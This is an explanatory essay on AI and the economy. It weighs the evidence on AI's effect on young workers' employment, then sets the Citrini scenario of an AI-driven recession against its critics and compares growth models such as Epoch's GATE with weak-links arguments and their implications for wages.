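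Pandemic overhiring may have happened in other exposed occupations too, and the evidence there is less clear because exposed young workers were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Their employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were over by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards. This is good evidence against the overhiring explanation, because a return to normal should have stopped once relative employment was back at its 2018–19 level. It is weaker evidence against slower changes, such as a long decline in demand for junior office staff that the pandemic interrupted.

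Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they took remote work into account. In the payroll data, the link mostly remains after accounting for remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls, and classified people by the seniority of their role instead of their age. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

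Jobs that people can do at home are often ones that AI can help with, so remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes the same connection in the French data, where junior hires in office occupations fell by 28 percent.

Controlling for education changes the gap the most. It halves the gap, and in the sample of firms followed since 2021 it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates, so comparing exposed and unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduate and non-graduate work.

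Whether to control for education depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic left them less prepared, or demand for them fell for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure, which controls for education, is better. But AI may be hurting graduates by replacing the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

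The strongest evidence in the payroll data that AI affects young workers' jobs comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it together with the model. With both measures considered together, a one standard deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with about 10 percent lower employment for workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 percent lower for those aged 26 to 30. For workers over 40, the effect was close to zero. In occupations where people worked together with Claude, employment of young workers did not fall significantly, and that of workers in their forties rose slightly. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this pattern, although occupations where people hand over tasks may differ from others in unmeasured ways.

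### Do national surveys agree?

Large firms and manufacturers are overrepresented among ADP's customers, and shops and restaurants are underrepresented, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in the survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance.

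The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed young workers fell 7 points behind in the ADP data but pulled 25 points ahead in the survey. Part of this difference arises because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey to allow for immigration. Without the weights, the overall gap is about 5 points instead of 2. The rest may reflect a real shift, in which young people who can't find office work at a bank find it at a hospital or a school. In that case, ADP's figures overstate what they lost.

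The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the whole American workforce. Its first report, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly changed. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the lab's October 2026 update still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

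The lab's researchers say their method might miss a small fire on the stove but would notice a burning house. A shortfall of 1 percent of employment, among people in their early twenties, is small enough that the method might miss it. The tracker is good evidence against mass unemployment caused by AI, but it provides little evidence for or against the ADP result.

Any effect of AI on jobs should be easier to see among recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking adds nearly two percentage points to the rate but doesn't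 change the result. The only warning sign was some evidence of higher unemployment in 2026 where more jobs allowed remote work.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared graduates by major and found larger effects. Among graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Both results can be right. If a fifth of graduates chose those majors, a 5-point fall among them would lower overall graduate employment by one point, which a monthly survey could easily miss. Employment rates also don't capture moves into lower-paying work, since a computer science graduate working in a shop counts as employed.

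### Which findings conflict

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | Employment 19 percent behind in exposed ones |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Chatbot users and non-users | Pay and hours within 2 percent |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | No difference in young staff |
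| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Young people's hires in more and less exposed occupations | Hires fell more in exposed ones |
| Kaymak, US | Unemployment in more and less exposed occupations | Rose more in exposed ones |
| Fairlie and Wu, US | Recent graduates and other groups | No clear rise in unemployment |

Most of these findings are compatible. Existing workers can keep their pay and hours while employers hire fewer beginners, so the Danish result on earnings doesn't contradict the American one on employment. The Danish register data also show the same decline in early-career jobs. A national total can hold steady while a small group falls behind.

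The two studies conflict mainly over the cause. If AI reduces junior hiring because it does junior work, employers who use more AI should cut junior hiring more, and in Denmark they didn't. Both studies can be right about AI if employers cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, or if the effect was still too small to find in 2024. The data in the two studies end eighteen months apart, and AI agents that can do a day's work by themselves mostly arrived in between. If neither explanation holds, something other than AI is hurting young people in exposed occupations, and it happens to correlate with the exposure ratings.

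There are smaller conflicts too. Kaymak finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, while the Yale tracker shows no link between AI and unemployment. The Californian evidence on layoffs is hard to reconcile with the falling rate of departures in ADP's data. Differences between countries are unlikely to explain either conflict, since all four studies are American.

Better data could settle much of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every employer's workers, with their ages and occupations. Such records would show whether the young people missing from ADP's firms work elsewhere, but not why they are missing. To learn that, researchers need to know which employers use AI. ADP removes firms' names before it shares its data, so researchers cannot match the firms to surveys of AI use. The Stanford team could only compare states.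 Among young people in the most exposed jobs, job losses were largest, about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most, but those states probably differ in many other ways.

Denmark already has the necessary records, and a new survey linked to pay data up to 2026 would test whether the result for workplaces still holds. Researchers could also ask employers who don't use AI whether they have cut junior hiring because they expect to use it, and look at AI-exposed occupations where privacy or safety rules prevent its use. If young people fall behind just as much there, AI tools are probably not the cause.

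Unemployment claims can help measure dismissals. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow AI-related job losses in California. But people who have never had a job generally can't claim, so claims data miss the group that matters most here. Following each graduating class through tax and payroll records, by subject and employer, would show how many graduates of subjects exposed to AI found no work, how many found other work, and what that work paid.

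## Could AI layoffs cause a slump? The Citrini scenario and its critics

Workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less. If enough well-paid people lost their jobs at once, even shops, builders and restaurants that don't use AI would lose sales, and might cut staff too. Economists call total spending on an economy's output *aggregate demand*, and they call a fall large enough to cause a recession a demand slump. The payroll studies have found no sign of one so far, and the best-known description of an AI slump is fictional.

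Citrini Research, a small firm that sells research to investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February 2026. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, by which time American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The firm calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", and ends the memo by reminding readers that the feedback loops it describes "have not begun".

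### The chain from layoffs to bad mortgages

The scenario runs in five steps:

1. AI agents learn to do office work, and firms cut staff. Profits and share prices rise at first.
2. Firms put part of the saving into more AI. In Citrini's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million.
3. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber and earns $45,000. People who still have jobs save more because they fear they will be next.
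4. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue. They buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs.
5. Loans go bad. Software companies default first, and then lenders start to doubt the $13 trillion of American home mortgages. If the mortgage market cracks, Citrini Research expects the fall in shares to reach 57 percent.

Citrini describes steps 1 to 4 as a loop with "no natural brake".

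Shares of software and finance companies, including many that the memo named, fell after it came out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip that self-published fiction helped cause. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith doubted that analysts had learned anything new about these companies and thought traders had simply panicked together. The fall is therefore poor evidence that the scenario is likely.

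Some of the memo's numbers depend on strong assumptions. In the scenario, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending (on things people can do without) by 3 to 4 percent. Citrini says white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of that spending, so if 2 percent of them stopped spending altogether, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. A drop of 3 to 4 percent requires that layoffs hit the highest earners hardest or that people who keep their jobs also cut back, and Citrini assumes both.

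### Where the saved wages go

When a firm stops paying a worker, the money goes elsewhere. In Citrini's example, the company saves $30 million in wages. Half goes to AI suppliers, who spend some of it on chips, electricity, buildings and their own staff. The other half becomes profit or lower prices. If prices fall, customers have more left to spend on other things. If profits rise, the owners can spend the money, invest it in new equipment, or save it. Even savings return to the economy if somebody borrows them to build or buy something.

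Demand falls only if the people who receive the money spend less of it than the laid-off workers did. Suppose the workers earned 100 and spent 90. The table shows how total spending changes depending on how much of that 100 its new recipients spend, whether on consumption or on new equipment and buildings. In the last column, the government also borrows to pay the workers benefits of 40, of which they spend 36.

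| Share of the saved wages spent | Change in spending, no benefits | Change in spending, benefits of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | −90 | −54 |
| 50 percent | −40 | −4 |
| 75 percent | −15 | +21 |
| 90 percent | 0 | +36 |
| 100 percent | +10 | +46 |

Without benefits, the recipients have to spend 90 percent of the money to prevent a shortfall. With benefits, 54 percent is enough.

If spending falls by 40, other people lose 40 of income. If they cut their own spending by half of what they lose, spending falls by another 20, then 10, and so on, for a total of 80. Each round is smaller than the last, so the slump eventually stops deepening. For it to continue, the Citrini scenario needs its fourth step, in which firms respond to every loss of sales by replacing more workers.

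### What the accounting argument proves

Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people. Many economists began their criticism with this idea. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of somebody's income. In the scenario, labour's share of GDP falls from 56 to 46 percent in four years, but those ten points go to owners of capital, who spend or invest them.

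Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply by the trading firm's strategist Frank Flight, also points out that if measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must be rising too.

This rules out a boom in output alongside a collapse in total spending, but it doesn't rule out a slump. The identity also holds in a depression, when people buy less, firms produce less, and incomes fall to match. Citrini's scenario has real GDP falling for two quarters in a row by the second quarter of 2027, which is consistent with the identity. The outcome depends on whether owners would spend enough to keep output up.

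Owners of capital would have to spend a lot more. Ten percent of American GDP is about $2.8 trillion a year. Albrecht points to the hundreds of billions that technology companies are spending on data centres, but in the scenario that spending comes to $600 to $800 billion a year, not much above the $650 billion that Citadel Securities gives for AI investment in early 2026. So data centres would absorb only a small part of the additional capital income, and owners would have to consume the rest or invest it elsewhere.

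Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that people would keep spending, because AI would create new products they want to buy and falling prices would make everybody's savings worth more. AI companies can also earn billions only if customers can afford what AI produces. The newsletter Very Serious quotes another economist, Brad DeLong, who calls the step from good news about productivity to a crash "a conjuring trick, not an argument".

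These are good reasons to expect spending to recover eventually. They are weaker reasons to expect it to recover quickly, because laid-off workers cut their spending within months and a new industry may take years to make up the difference.

### What the data showed in February

Flight also cited current data showing that unemployment was 4.28 percent, job adverts for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before, and the share of people who used generative AI for work every day was steady. Data centre construction was adding building jobs. These numbers count against the scenario's claim that AI layoffs began in early 2026, but they are weak evidence against its recession, which starts a year later.

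Flight's longer-term argument is about computing power. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more of it than people now use, and the rising demand would push up its price. Firms would stop replacing workers in any task where AI cost more than a worker. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, published in April, Flight (2026) wrote that markets had underestimated how much computing AI needs.

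How much protection this gives depends on how much cheaper AI is than the worker. Citrini compares a product manager who costs $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month, with an AI agent that costs $200 a month. If those figures are right, the price of AI could rise 75-fold before the manager became cheaper. If an agent costs $5,000 a month to run, a threefold rise would be enough.

### A model in which firms automate too much

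Citrini's memo has no explicit economic model. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the step where every firm acts sensibly but all end up worse off.

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, a saving of 70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other 70 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 35 in sales. If seven equal firms make up the industry, the one that automates loses only 5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other 30.

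Each additional task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms stop at some point. In the paper's illustrative example with seven firms, each automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all of them would earn the highest profits at 35 percent. A firm does best at 65 percent whatever the others do, so an agreement to automate less wouldn't hold. More competitors make the problem worse, and a monopolist doesn't have it because it bears the whole loss itself.

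This result depends on the assumptions that owners spend none of their profits in the industry and that laid-off workers recover less than their old pay. If workers recovered all their old pay, firms would automate the right amount, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem shrinks but does not disappear when owners spend some of their profits in the industry.

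The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the example. If workers spend half their income in an "industry", that industry must be a large part of the economy, so the owners would do much of their spending there too.

The model also lacks Citrini's spiral. How much a firm automates doesn't depend on how weak demand is, so firms automate too much and then stop. Output doesn't fall either, because in the basic version AI produces exactly what the workers did, and weaker spending only lowers prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the lower prices as a loss to firms but not as a gain to customers. The model is better evidence that competition can push firms to automate too much than that the excess automation would cause a recession.

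They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on rivals, which is 30 in the example. They find that a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, would not change firms' decisions. It would still support spending, which is what matters in a slump.

### A model with a real slump

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents a model in which output does fall. Workers spend everything they earn, owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they get richer, and wages adjust slowly. When AI can do more tasks, income shifts from workers to owners, so consumption falls, and firms invest less because they expect weak sales. Output falls and unemployment rises even though productivity has gone up.

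The model's accounting can be used to estimate roughly how large the slump would be. If workers receive 56 percent of income and spend it all, owners' consumption and investment make up the other 44 percent of output. Suppose labour's share drops to 46 percent, as Citrini imagines, and owners spend no more than before. Output then has to shrink until owners' unchanged spending makes up 54 percent of it, a fall of about 19 percent. To prevent any fall, owners would have to raise their spending by almost a quarter.

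This happens if nobody responds. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to maintain full employment, the same advance in AI causes a boom. Investment rises first, and workers later consume more too, because total output has grown by more than their share has shrunk. Fornaro and Wolf disagree with Citrini, which argues that rate cuts can't help because they don't make human work valuable again. Cheaper borrowing can still create demand for other things people make.

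Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to this policy. The first is that the central bank has to accept inflation. Automation reduces demand for labour, so real wages have to fall at first to keep everybody employed, and because employers rarely cut pay in dollar terms, prices have to rise instead. The second limit comes later, when weak consumption may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks can hardly cut rates that far. Cowen expects prices to fall rather than rise. Flight sees spending on AI as inflationary in the near term, but thinks higher productivity slows inflation in the medium term.

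Governments could then subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour, which would make workers cheaper to employ and raise their take-home pay. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not forecasting a slump.

### When the alarm could hold

A sudden fall in labour's share of income would be more dangerous than a gradual one, because laid-off workers need time to find new jobs and owners need time to find new uses for their profits. According to Citrini, labour's share of American GDP fell from 64 to 56 percent between 1974 and 2024, and the economy kept growing. The scenario has a larger fall in four years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*, reports that some analysts see support for Citrini in the "Engels pause", a period of early industrialisation in which British wages stagnated while output per person grew. Because output grew, the episode is a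 better precedent for rising inequality than for a slump.

The shortfall in spending is largest if AI profits go to a few very rich people who save most of them, and if businesses see little worth building. AI companies are investing heavily now, but a slump becomes more likely if that investment falls while layoffs continue.

Weak demand leads to unemployment because employers are slow to cut pay and prices are slow to fall. If pay and prices adjusted at once, laid-off workers could find other jobs by accepting lower pay, and consumers could buy more with the same money.

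Falling wages and prices can make fixed debts harder to repay. Suppose the product manager pays $3,000 a month on a mortgage. That is 20 percent of her old salary, but 80 percent of what she earns as a driver. If many people like her default, banks lend less, and spending falls further. Citrini's case is strongest here, because debt turns some households' lost income into a shortage of credit for everyone.

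AI could also reduce demand without any layoffs. In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, Bivens argued that high share prices have done more than AI investment to support spending, and that spending driven by AI is fragile. If AI companies disappointed investors, shareholders would feel poorer and might spend less. Unlike the slump Citrini describes, this one would happen because AI did less than investors expected.

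### Jobs and spending since February 2026

The scenario's first dated signs of trouble come in October 2026, when job openings fall below 5.5 million and there are 1.7 unemployed people for each opening. That implies about 9.4 million unemployed, or 5.5 percent of the labour force, compared with 4.28 percent in February.

Neither Fairlie and Wu nor the Yale Budget Lab found clear signs that AI was raising unemployment in the months since then, but ADP's payroll records show weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI.

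Citi's *The Short and Long* (2026), a third-quarter outlook for investors, describes business spending as robust and led by AI, and the broader economic expansion as on track.

This is also roughly what Citrini imagined for 2026, with strong investment and weak hiring before the damage spread. The two sides disagree about consumer spending. In the scenario, high earners live on their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and new claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000 in the third quarter. The critics expect consumer spending to keep growing even if labour's share of income falls.

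## Will growth become explosive? Epoch's GATE model against weak links

Citrini's recession and the growth boom that Epoch AI has modelled both begin when AI takes over much of the work people now do. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), society spends the extra output on more chips and better AI, which take over more work, and the world economy eventually grows by about 30 percent a year. Economists who expect much less growth think the work AI can't do will hold this loop back for decades, though they don't deny that it could exist.

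### Machines that build machines

Korinek's slides, published by the Bank of England, divide economic history by the input that limits production. Before industrialisation that input was land, because a good harvest led to more people but not more fields. In the industrial age it has been labour, because factories can make more machines but not more workers. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, factories could produce labour too.

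The growth rate would then follow from simple accounting, which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving sets out in a technical note:

growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per unit of machinery) − share of machinery that wears out

Jones and Tonetti start their simulation of the American economy with 20 percent of output invested, 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, and $2.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output, so each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year. If machines could produce that much without workers, growth would be 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.03, or an ordinary 3 percent a year. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get 18 percent because they assume more productive machines, whose high return leads people to invest 56 percent of output (0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18). Full automation stops a scarce workforce from limiting growth,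 but the rate still depends on how much the machines produce and how much people invest.

Growth speeds up further if the machines keep improving. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), a review of the theory published in final form in 2026, describes robots whose number doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Some economists use "explosion" only for this kind of growth, where the rate keeps rising. In some models, output becomes infinite by a definite date. No real economy can do that, so the date only marks the point where the model stops being usable.

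### How GATE turns investment into growth

GATE runs as a loop:

1. Society invests in chips, in research on better chips, and in research on better algorithms. The model combines them into one quantity, *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Developers use part of this compute to train AI. Between a starting threshold and full automation, every tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do an equal further share of tasks. If five such increases separate the two points, each adds about 20 percent of all tasks.
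3. The rest of the compute runs the trained AI as "digital workers". Their number on any task is the compute assigned to it, divided by the compute it takes to replace one person there.
4. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output. A planner who looks ahead divides it between consumption and new investment, and the loop starts again.

Epoch AI's GATE model produces high growth without assuming that cheap AI work can substitute for everything else. It allows only values of σ below 1 between tasks, so the tasks left to people always limit total output. A rough calculation with its production function shows why growth can still be fast long before AI does every task.

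Suppose σ is 0.5, AI work is plentiful on the tasks AI can do, and displaced workers move freely to other tasks, as they do in GATE's default setting. If AI's share of tasks then rises from 30 to 40 percent, the economy's effective supply of labour rises by 36 percent, because (0.70/0.60)² is 1.36. Output rises by about 20 percent if the stock of buildings and equipment stays the same, and by 36 percent if that stock also grows by 36 percent. If displaced workers can't change tasks, output rises by between 10 and 17 percent.

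If that step takes one year, these figures are annual growth rates. If it takes ten years, it adds only one to three percentage points a year. GATE's growth forecast therefore depends largely on how quickly AI takes over tasks, and Epoch AI assumes from the start that full automation is possible. Users can switch on an option in which investors doubt this, but full automation always remains possible in the simulation.

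*GATE* lists several reasons its results may be too high. It lets workers move without friction, which may give an aggressive estimate of the pace. Its planner counts all the benefits of research to society, while real companies capture only some of them and so invest less, which may cause "a substantial upward bias". The model also leaves out shortages of training data and does not distinguish office work from manual work. However, it also leaves out any help AI could give to research outside AI and chips, which pushes its results down.

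### Half of all tasks become free

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the standard reply to forecasts of explosive growth, which is that the tasks AI can't do limit total output. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks "weak links".

Let s be the share of all spending that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and let x be how many times more of those tasks the economy now gets. With a standard production function,

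(new output / old output)^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) + s × x^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the last term shrinks towards zero as x grows. If AI makes the tasks free and unlimited, the term disappears, which leaves

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If half of all tasks become free, 1/(1 − s) is 2. Output then rises to 1.2 times its old level at σ = 0.2, 2 times at σ = 0.5, and 512 times at σ = 0.9. These figures assume that the workers who used to do the free tasks now do nothing. If people did all the work to begin with, and the displaced half move to the remaining tasks, twice as much of that work gets done and each figure doubles. The table gives output as a multiple of its old level.

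| Share of tasks that become free | Displaced workers | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Stay idle | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 2 percent | Move | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 50 percent | Stay idle | 1.2 | 2 | 512 |
| 50 percent | Move | 2.4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 95 percent | Stay idle | 2.1 | 20 | 512 billion |
| 95 percent | Move | 42 | 400 | 10 trillion |

In the top rows, picking the wrong σ puts the answer off by a few percent of GDP, or at most a fifth. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all of it free would raise output by roughly 2 percent at σ = 0.5. The choice of σ matters even less when AI only makes tasks somewhat cheaper, as in most forecasts for the next few years.

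In the bottom rows, the gain depends almost entirely on σ, but even a low σ permits a very large gain once people move to the work that remains. If AI takes over all the tasks, s is 1, the formula divides by zero, and the weak-links argument no longer applies. The growth forecast then depends on how one accounts for machines that build machines. Someone who believes in weak links and someone who expects explosive growth can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the last few percent of tasks will ever be automated.

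### Where estimates of σ come from

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They didn't estimate it themselves but chose it from studies of a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

Economists measure that by looking at what firms do when wages rise relative to the price of machines. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent and machine prices don't change. If firms keep using the same mix of workers and machines, the ratio of their spending on workers to their spending on machines rises by 10 percent. If they replace some workers with machines, the ratio rises by less. It rises by about 7 percent when the elasticity is 0.3, and not at all when it is 1. A review of many such studies argues for an average of 0.3. One recent paper found 0.4 to 0.5, and another found 0.5 to 0.7.

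These estimates include cases in which a firm hands a whole task over to machines, which is more flexible than swapping one task for another, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ. Before any workers move to other tasks, making half of all tasks free would raise output by 35 percent if σ is 0.3 and to about five times its original level if σ is 0.7.

Their other evidence comes from computers. The price of computing has collapsed, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as expected when σ is below 1. But the decline alone doesn't support a value as low as 0.3. If computing had become 20 percent cheaper every year for 25 years, and firms had used it for the same tasks throughout, a σ of 0.3 would have cut the share to about 0.1 percent. The share stayed higher because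 firms kept finding new tasks for computers. It therefore reflects both low substitution between tasks and steady automation of new ones, and we can't separate the two effects using this figure alone.

More importantly, all the estimates come from modest changes in cost, but forecasters apply them to work that becomes nearly free. σ may also rise over time. Estimates for energy, which Trammell and Korinek cite, are well below 1 over short periods but rise significantly over longer ones, as people replace cars, boilers and factories. If the same holds for office work, weak links would slow the first years of an AI boom more than the later ones.

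### Explosive growth in a model with weak links

Weak links don't rule out fast growth, because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks as machines take over the others. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and capital keeps up, output per person grows at roughly

growth ≈ fraction of remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − σ)

In Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, σ is 0.5, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and growth is 2 percent, about what rich countries have had for a century. For growth of 30 percent, machines would have to take over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year, or nearly three-quarters of today's human work in a decade. If σ were 0.3, they would have to take over 17 percent a year.

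Jones and Tonetti estimate that the growth rate in American business since 1950 has been 1.7 percent a year. Their simulation adds a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one run, AI continues past trends. Growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

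Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. It quotes the paper's fast-case growth for 2040 as 13 percent, but the March 2026 draft gives just under 10 percent and includes a warning that its numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute largely to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks.

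The sober run is less secure than its small numbers suggest. In this model the long-run outcome depends on one number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. It is 0.95 in the run that continues past trends, and the long-run growth rate there is

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.19

So even this economy is heading for 19 percent a year, and gets there so slowly that nobody now alive would see it. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula for Φ based on past data:

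Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.7% / (1 − σ)) / 3%

The result is about 1 when σ = 0.3. Raising σ to 0.5, with nothing else changed, increases it to 1.3, and the same history then leads to explosive growth.

The 1.7 percent is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti had an AI model, OpenAI's Deep Research, list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had automated each one in past decades. When they halved the resulting rate, their figure for how much faster machines improve than people fell from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. Their finding that growth accelerates slowly while many weak links remain follows from the structure of the model, but the dates depend on a measurement that other researchers have yet to repeat.

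### What happens to wages

Fast growth can make workers richer or poorer. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation at first raises wages because people become the scarce input in the remaining tasks. But if automation outpaces investment so much that there are fewer machines per automated task than people per remaining task, firms move some people back to tasks that machines can also do. Workers then earn only as much as the machines that could replace them.

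They simulated a scenario in which AI can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. With the paper's parameter values, a worker earns 1.40 units of output at the start and 0.50 after the collapse, a fall of 64 percent, while the economy grows by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another scenario, AI takes over many tasks quickly but can't do the remaining ones for a long time. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

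In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion about pay. He assumes that AI can eventually do any work if it gets enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. AI then takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or the arts. A person's wage can't rise above the cost of the compute that would replace her. If replacing an accountant takes a thousandth of a data centre, she can earn no more than a thousandth of what the data centre earns. As compute multiplies, her share of total income shrinks towards zero. The title refers to what would happen if people stopped working. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's future hardly anyone would notice.

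Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always produce what they did before in a zone without AI, so nobody can pay them less than that. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and Restrepo points out that it fails if workers also need another input that the AI economy competes for.

In Korinek and Suh's model, workers need machines. When AI can use the same machines profitably, the yearly return on a unit of capital rises from about 0.16 to 0.50. Workers who went back to the old methods would have to pay that higher rate for their machines, which would leave them with 0.50 each, the same as the collapsed wage. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether people could still afford the tools of their old jobs. Restrepo's result is hard to apply to real workers because nearly all of them use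 buildings, vehicles and equipment that somebody else owns.

According to Trammell and Korinek, theory can't determine whether wages will rise or fall. They compare robots with immigrants. If immigrants have somewhat different skills from existing residents, the residents gain as a group, though workers in competing jobs may lose. Wages fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people and both need a resource that can't expand, such as land.

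Restrepo says his model has no growth explosion, but by "explosion" he means output becoming infinite. Output in his model grows as fast as compute, so if compute doubled every two years, output would grow 41 percent a year, well above the usual threshold for explosive growth. He treats the growth of compute as given, while in GATE people decide how much compute to buy, and a richer economy buys more.

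Estimates of when there will be enough compute to match the human population differ by more than a decade. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so existing computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Trammell and Korinek use 10¹⁵ for the brain and a newer count of chips, and get 10 million people. If the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, as it has for six years, it would match the world's 8 billion people in about 8 years starting from the highest of these estimates, or 19 years starting from the lowest.

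### Laws, hands, energy and history

Rules may keep AI out of some work even when it does that work well. AI Frontiers cites health care, which is about 10 percent of GDP in rich countries. The EU's AI Act classifies medical AI as high-risk, courts have not settled who is liable when an algorithm misses a tumour, and medical boards decide slowly. Optimists reply that financial incentives will lead people to find ways around such obstacles, and that AI can do much of the compliance work itself.

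A permanent ban on automating some tasks would limit growth less than it seems. Suppose the law reserved a tenth of all tasks for people and AI made everything else free. With σ = 0.3, output could still rise 27-fold if everybody moved into the reserved work, which is enough for about twelve years of 30 percent growth. Slow approval is a more serious obstacle because it lowers the fraction of tasks that machines take over each year, and growth depends directly on that fraction. Some people might welcome a few permanent bans, since Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, can keep wages rising after machines become able to do everything.

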